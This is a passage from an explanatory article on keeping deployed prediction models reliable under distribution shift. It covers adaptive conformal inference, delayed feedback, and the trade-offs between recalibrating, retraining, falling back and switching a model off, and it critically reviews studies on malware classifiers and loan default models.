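| 2 | 0.055 | 94.5% | Outside | 0.055 − 0.045 = 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 99% | Inside | 0.010 + 0.005 = 0.015 |

One miss lowers the value by as much as nine hits raise it, which pushes the long-run share of misses towards one in ten. If α_t drops below zero, the range becomes infinitely wide, so the next outcome cannot be a miss. Gibbs and Candès prove that over T predictions, the share of misses differs from α by at most:

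(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γT)

This holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen to make the method fail. With the values above, the share of misses over 1,000 predictions must be within 1.9 percentage points of 10%. With γ = 0.005, the value the researchers used in their experiments, the limit is 18 points and falls below 2 only after about 10,000 predictions. A larger step gives a tighter guarantee but makes the ranges swing more between too wide and too narrow.

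In tests on share prices, the fixed method failed badly for some companies, such as the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method kept its coverage near 90% over two-year periods for all 12 shares examined. It also maintained its coverage in a simulated election night in which about 3,000 US counties reported their votes from east to west, while the fixed method's coverage dropped when the count moved into a new time zone.

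### What the average does not cover

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the ordinary one because it holds only on average over the whole stream of predictions. A method that gave an infinitely wide range nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time would also miss exactly 10% of outcomes. A hospital could meet the target over a year while most of the misses fell in the first two weeks of an epidemic, or on one group of patients. A doctor therefore can't assume the range for a particular patient has a 90% chance of being right. Gibbs and Candès show that coverage stays close to the target at most moments if changes are small, but only under a simplified model of how the world changes.

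The original method also assumes that each outcome arrives before the next prediction. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, study what happens when it arrives τ steps later. Their version corrects the range for a new prediction using the outcome of the prediction made τ steps before:

α_t+τ = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

With daily forecasts and a 30-day delay, the method behaves like 30 copies of itself taking turns, each correcting itself only once every 30 days. If all the copies start from the same value, the limit on the long-run error becomes 30 times as large. A team would need 30,000 predictions, or about 82 years of daily forecasts, to get the guarantee that 1,000 predictions give without a delay.

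If all predictions share one value of α_t instead, the correction can go too far. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) notes that delays can increase overshoot because the method makes several predictions before an update's effect appears. After a sudden change, 30 narrow ranges might all miss before the first outcome is known. Even with γ = 0.005, those misses would lower α_t from 0.1 to below zero, and the method would give infinitely wide ranges when slightly wider ones might have been enough.

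How much a delay matters depends on how long conditions last. El Halabi and Brandt simulated forecast errors that depended on earlier errors to varying degrees, and measured each series' "memory", the time it took for this dependence to mostly fade. In the simplest kind of series, adapting produced better ranges when the delay was much shorter than the memory, though coverage fell to 83–86% for the series with the longest memory. The benefit was mostly gone once the delay was as long as the memory. When errors were independent, adapting only made the ranges worse, by up to 7%, whatever the delay. Waiting 30 days for outcomes may therefore be acceptable if a model's errors change over a year, but if they change within a week, the outcomes will reflect conditions that no longer apply.

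### Retrain, recalibrate, fall back or switch off

Once a team suspects a problem, its main options include recalibrating and retraining the model. Recalibration adjusts the model's probabilities but keeps its ranking of cases, so it can't help a model that ranks them in the wrong order. It suits label shift and needs relatively few outcomes. Retraining can repair the ranking, but it needs a larger set of recent outcomes and a new round of tests.

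Falling back on a simpler rule is faster because it needs no new outcomes. A hospital could return to a checklist of vital signs, and a lender could tighten its income requirements. The team has to choose and test the rule before it is needed, and check that a change that breaks the model would not also break the rule. A partial fallback keeps the model for clear cases and refers the rest to people, as some malware detectors do.

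Switching the model off makes sense when no safe rule is available, or when the model's outputs are themselves doing harm. The University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts because it judged that they were doing harm. People then have to do the work without the model, so a team should check that they still can.

Switching to a fallback can be worthwhile even if the alarm is probably false. Suppose a model has an error rate of 5% when it works and 15% when it is broken, and a simple rule always has an error rate of 9%. The rule makes fewer errors on average if the chance that the model is broken is above 40%. An alarm that is right half the time would justify using the rule while the team investigates, although it might not justify an expensive retraining. The threshold is lower if the broken model's errors are also more harmful.

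### Updates triggered by drift

A drift alarm is useful if retraining when it goes off gives better results than retraining on a fixed schedule. Berruz Chungata and colleagues tested alarms on models that classify Android malware by family. The best alarm used a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around most of the samples in a batch without needing labels. If the ratio of samples outside the boundary to samples inside it changed enough in a later batch, the alarm went off and the researchers retrained the classifier.

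Averaged over 20 pairs of families, the researchers' most accurate type of model was right 82% of the time when never retrained, 97% when retrained on every batch of 50 samples, and 95% when retrained only after an alarm. Waiting for an alarm avoided about 65% of the retraining. This suggests that the alarms went off at useful times, but the researchers did not compare them with a fixed schedule that retrained equally often, such as on every third batch. They also tuned the models on the test data and assumed that labels for retraining were available immediately, so results in live use would probably be worse.

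Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared update policies on 1.35 million US loans issued from 2007 to 2018, about 20% of which defaulted. They trained a model on the loans from before 2010 and tested it on loans from each of the next nine years. They set the cost of a retraining at 5 units and the cost of a recalibration at 1.

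The drift-triggered policy measured how much the inputs had changed. It left the model unchanged if the change was small, recalibrated it if the change was moderate and calibration was poor, and retrained it if the change was large. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual default rates. Instability is the sum of the average yearly changes in AUROC and calibration error.

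| Policy | AUROC | Calibration error | Instability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Act on drift | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

With one retraining and two recalibrations in nine years, the drift-triggered policy achieved about three-fifths of the AUROC gain from yearly retraining. At the stated costs, those three updates should total 7 units. The other 5 units in its total may be for the model's initial training, which the "no updates" total leaves out.

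Rahman and Tabassum emphasise that the drift-triggered policy was also the most stable. This is weaker evidence in its favour, because the difference from yearly retraining is only 0.002, the confidence intervals overlap almost completely, and a model that is equally bad every year would be perfectly stable. The researchers also chose the drift thresholds using the same nine years on which they reported the results, which a lender setting its thresholds in 2010 could not have done.

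The study assumed that all of each year's outcomes were known in time for the next decision, although a lender would still be waiting for many of them. This affects the drift-triggered policy too, because some of its actions depend on calibration error and AUROC, which both require outcomes.

The recalibration results may be the most useful to a lender. Recalibrating every year reduced calibration error almost as much as retraining every year, at a fifth of the cost. It was less stable than retraining, probably because each correction followed the previous year's defaults too closely. Fitting each correction to two or three years of outcomes might help. A lender that mainly needs accurate probabilities to set interest rates could recalibrate every year and retrain less often. A lender that needs to decide which applicants to reject depends more on how the model ranks them, which recalibration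 did not change.
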